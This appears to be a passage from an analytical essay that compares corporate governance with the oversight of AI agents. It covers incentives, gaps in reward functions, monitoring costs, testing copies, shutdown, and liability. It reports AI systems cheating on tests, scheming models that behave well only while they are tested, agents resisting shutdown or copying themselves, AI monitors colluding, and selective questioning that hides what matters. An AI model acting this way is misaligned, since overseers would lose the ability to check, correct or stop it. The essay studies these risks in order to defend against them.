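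Phelps and Ranson hoped that language models might respond to incentives much as a salesperson responds to a bonus, but left this for later experiments. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) studied this with a mathematical model of long-lived personal AI agents and a test of two language models on 60 tasks. The test included no monetary payments and ran each combination only once, so it can't settle whether paying an AI agent would work. The paper measures behaviour and does not claim that an AI agent wants to keep its position or feels loyalty.

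A company that wants to change an employee's contract often has to offer something in return. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, considered whether a powerful AI system that could resist changes to its goal might likewise have to be "bought out". They called such ideas speculative, and it is hard to see what the designers could offer. Suppose a system's goal is to move as many boxes as possible, and its designers now want it to stop at a hundred. Only more boxes would count towards its existing goal, so they would have to promise it extra boxes to make it move fewer.

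Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem, because many AI failures come from a lack of ability. A bonus would not help a customer-service AI agent that gives a false answer about an unfamiliar refund. Such failures should become rarer as AI systems improve, but greater ability does not by itself correct a system's aims.

### Instructions with gaps

No company writes its manager a contract that covers every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared such contracts with the reward functions of AI systems, which score how good each outcome is, and found that both have gaps for similar reasons. People can't foresee everything, and trying to foresee more takes effort. Contracts can't depend on things no court could check, much as rewards can't depend on things no known method can teach. People also leave gaps deliberately when they expect to know more later.

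Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each one. One day there is a vase in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, even if her contract didn't mention vases either. She knows her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would probably feel guilty as well. Her real contract includes unwritten rules, which lawyers call implied terms.

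The designers can't solve this by adding a rule against breaking vases. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should perhaps go straight through. If the patients regard the vase as sacred and believe breaking it would make them sicker, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that writing down all of a community's norms was as impossible as writing a complete contract. They wanted AI systems to predict whether a community would condemn an action in the circumstances, and to count that condemnation against the action. They thought fines and lost jobs would be hard to apply to AI, but that designers could build something like the worker's guilt into a system's goals.

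Language models have made the first half of this proposal much easier since 2019 because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. A current model can readily explain why people mind broken vases, but it may still give the norm too little weight. The models that cheated in ImpossibleBench violated even their written instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an AI agent doesn't automatically know an organisation's standards of conduct, and may struggle to balance them against other instructions even when someone supplies them.

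In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to invest $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which website to use, what to sell or how to advertise. Under agency law, a human agent should work out what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes ask. Developers might train AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, but an agent that asks about every advertisement saves its user little work.

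Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that a system's willingness to ask for human input could reveal something about its aims. Economists have long argued that employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. If human correction hinders a badly aligned system's aims more than a well-aligned one's, willingness to seek correction would be evidence of good alignment. But the signal would be worthless if a badly aligned system could ask many harmless questions and leave out the one that mattered.

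### Monitoring fast and opaque work

Shareholders can't watch everything a manager does, but a manager makes a limited number of large decisions, and at human speed. Kolt expects highly capable AI agents to be expensive to monitor because they may work much faster than people and in far greater numbers. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour working days. Checking one in a hundred at random takes only 50 minutes, but if a single action that day is harmful, the reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of seeing it.

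Adding reviewers would not help if they can't judge the decisions. Kolt quotes the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. The owner in Aghion and Tirole's model has the same problem when she can't understand her manager's projects.

The law requires a human agent to tell the principal any important facts he knows. Kolt points out that researchers still don't know how to establish what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports this accurately. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons. An AI agent may have read documents that its supervisor has not. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that people with access can read but not easily interpret. And when it explains a decision, it may leave out the reasoning that produced that decision. Developers can now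 often read a model's intermediate reasoning because it is in words, but Rauba and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder if more advanced models reason in internal numbers instead.

A principal could use other AI systems as monitors. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, and cites experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise or judge a stronger one. If it can, people might be able to rely on monitors they already understand fairly well. But monitors can have the same faults as the systems they monitor, and people who trust them may stop doing their own checks.

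Several monitors are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five monitors misses half of all harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same action only about 3 per cent of the time. If they are copies of one model and miss the same actions, all five fail together half the time, which is no better than using one monitor. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* makes a related assumption, that the strength of checking is fixed, and notes that one of its main results fails if the AI agent can influence which check it will face.

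### Testing copies

Bennedsen and his colleagues had to use the sex of firstborn children to study managers because nobody can run the same Danish company twice with different chief executives. AI developers can do something very close to this. They can start two copies of an AI agent from the same point, tell only one that an auditor will read its work, and compare the results. Phelps and Ranson aimed for thirty runs in each condition.

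Kolt lists other advantages. AI agents can automatically keep detailed records of what they do. Developers know how they designed a system and what data they trained it on, whereas no board knows everything that shaped its chief executive. Researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. In one study, they built models that behaved deceptively to test various safeguards.

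Tests are best at finding faults that are fairly common. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. A fault that occurs in one run out of a million will almost certainly not appear in those 300 runs, but it will appear about once a day if people give the model a million tasks a day.

This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use. A competent schemer of the kind Cotra described would behave well in all 300 runs. Developers can make tests harder to recognise, and they can also look inside the model. Their tools for studying an agent are much better than a board's, but are least reliable against an agent that can tell when someone is studying it.

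### Penalties and dismissal

A manager who steals can lose his job, his reputation and his freedom. The threat restrains him because he cares about all three. Kolt doubts that fines, prison or disgrace would deter an AI agent that is indifferent to them. Training AI agents to value their freedom could backfire by giving them a reason to resist being switched off.

Courts can still punish the people and companies behind an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. The paper also reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If such cases succeed, the usual corporate penalties will give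 developers a stronger reason to control their systems, even if the systems are indifferent to punishment.

Dismissal works without changing the agent's motives because it removes the agent. A board that replaces its chief executive gets a different person, but a user who stops one AI agent and starts another from the same model gets the same tendencies. Only the developer can retrain or withdraw the model. Kolt adds that switching off an AI agent may be very expensive once a business depends on it, and difficult if the agent can resist.

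AI agents might also help one another. Fama and Jensen's division between the people who propose a decision and those who approve it protects shareholders only if the two groups don't collude. METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had acted together in the test that led to the attack on the software company Hugging Face, which California's lawsuit cites. So a principal who uses some AI agents to watch others can't assume that the agents will stay independent of one another.

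Blycha and colleagues also cite an October 2026 report in which Anthropic, another AI developer, said that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, a developer could withdraw a model without removing every copy. However, in September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced a system that confines each AI agent to a restricted environment and can isolate it from separate hardware if it tries to leave.

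For now, developers can refuse to release a model, much as an owner can turn down a proposal she does not trust. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The public had no vote on that decision, so people outside the company depend on developers to keep refusing when a rival might gain from the delay.

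### No share price and no limit on losses

Shareholders can use the share price to judge plans they can't understand, but nobody trades shares in the work of a single AI agent. A developer's share price, if it has one, reflects what investors expect the developer to earn, so it leaves out harm to other people unless the developer is likely to pay for it. The people harmed by Mark's recommendations never had a contract with him.

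Small shareholders can also tolerate ignorance because limited liability caps their losses and they can spread their savings. Many users of AI agents risk just as little, such as the price of a ticket if an agent books the wrong train. But an AI agent with access to a company's systems may do damage worth far more than the task, and outsiders may bear much of it. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an AI agent pay for the harm it does even if they were not at fault, as an open legal question. They warn that the size of this risk could discourage companies from using AI agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure it.

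Spreading savings across many companies protects an investor less if those companies rely on the same AI system. Suppose she holds shares in fifty companies, each with a 2 per cent chance every year of making a ruinous mistake. If their managers make mistakes independently, she loses about one company a year on average. If all fifty instead rely on one AI system with a hidden flaw that has a 2 per cent chance each year of ruining them all, the average is the same, but she typically loses none for decades and then all fifty at once.

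An owner who can't check proposals may do better to refuse them all if the bad ones lose enough, but she may not notice this when losses are rare. Suppose an AI agent makes a hundred proposals, of which ninety-nine would earn $1 million each and one would lose $200 million. An owner who approves them all loses $101 million overall, but her record looks excellent until she approves the bad one. If the worst outcome is the one Christiano feared, in which people lose control of the future, later profits can't make up for it and investors can't diversify against it.

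### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | In large companies | With AI agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many owners have to act together | Each waits for others to pay | One user decides alone, but a public has to organise | Fails for one user, holds for a public |
| The principals want similar things | Most shareholders want a more valuable company | User, developer and society often disagree | Weaker |
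| The agent's interests are given | Managers bring their own | Developers shape them, imperfectly | Holds in part |
| Pay can align the agent | Works, with known distortions | Money means nothing to an AI agent by default | Mostly fails |
| Shared norms fill gaps in instructions | Managers know them and fear penalties | Models know many norms but may give them little weight | Holds in part |
| The principal can check some of the work | Slow decisions, audited accounts | Fast, numerous and opaque actions, but detailed records | Harder in use |
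| Nobody can rerun the agent's decisions | True of every manager | Developers can copy and test a model | Fails, to the principal's advantage |
| Monitors are independent of the agent | Auditors and directors, sometimes too friendly | AI monitors may share faults or cooperate with the agent | Doubtful |
| The principal can dismiss the agent | Costly, but the replacement is a different person | Only the developer can change or withdraw the model | Holds so far, mainly for developers |
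| A price sums up the results | Share prices, with errors | None for the AI agent's work | Fails |
| Losses have a limit, and investors can spread them | Limited liability and many companies | True of small tasks, but not of harm to outsiders or shared flaws | Fails where stakes are highest |
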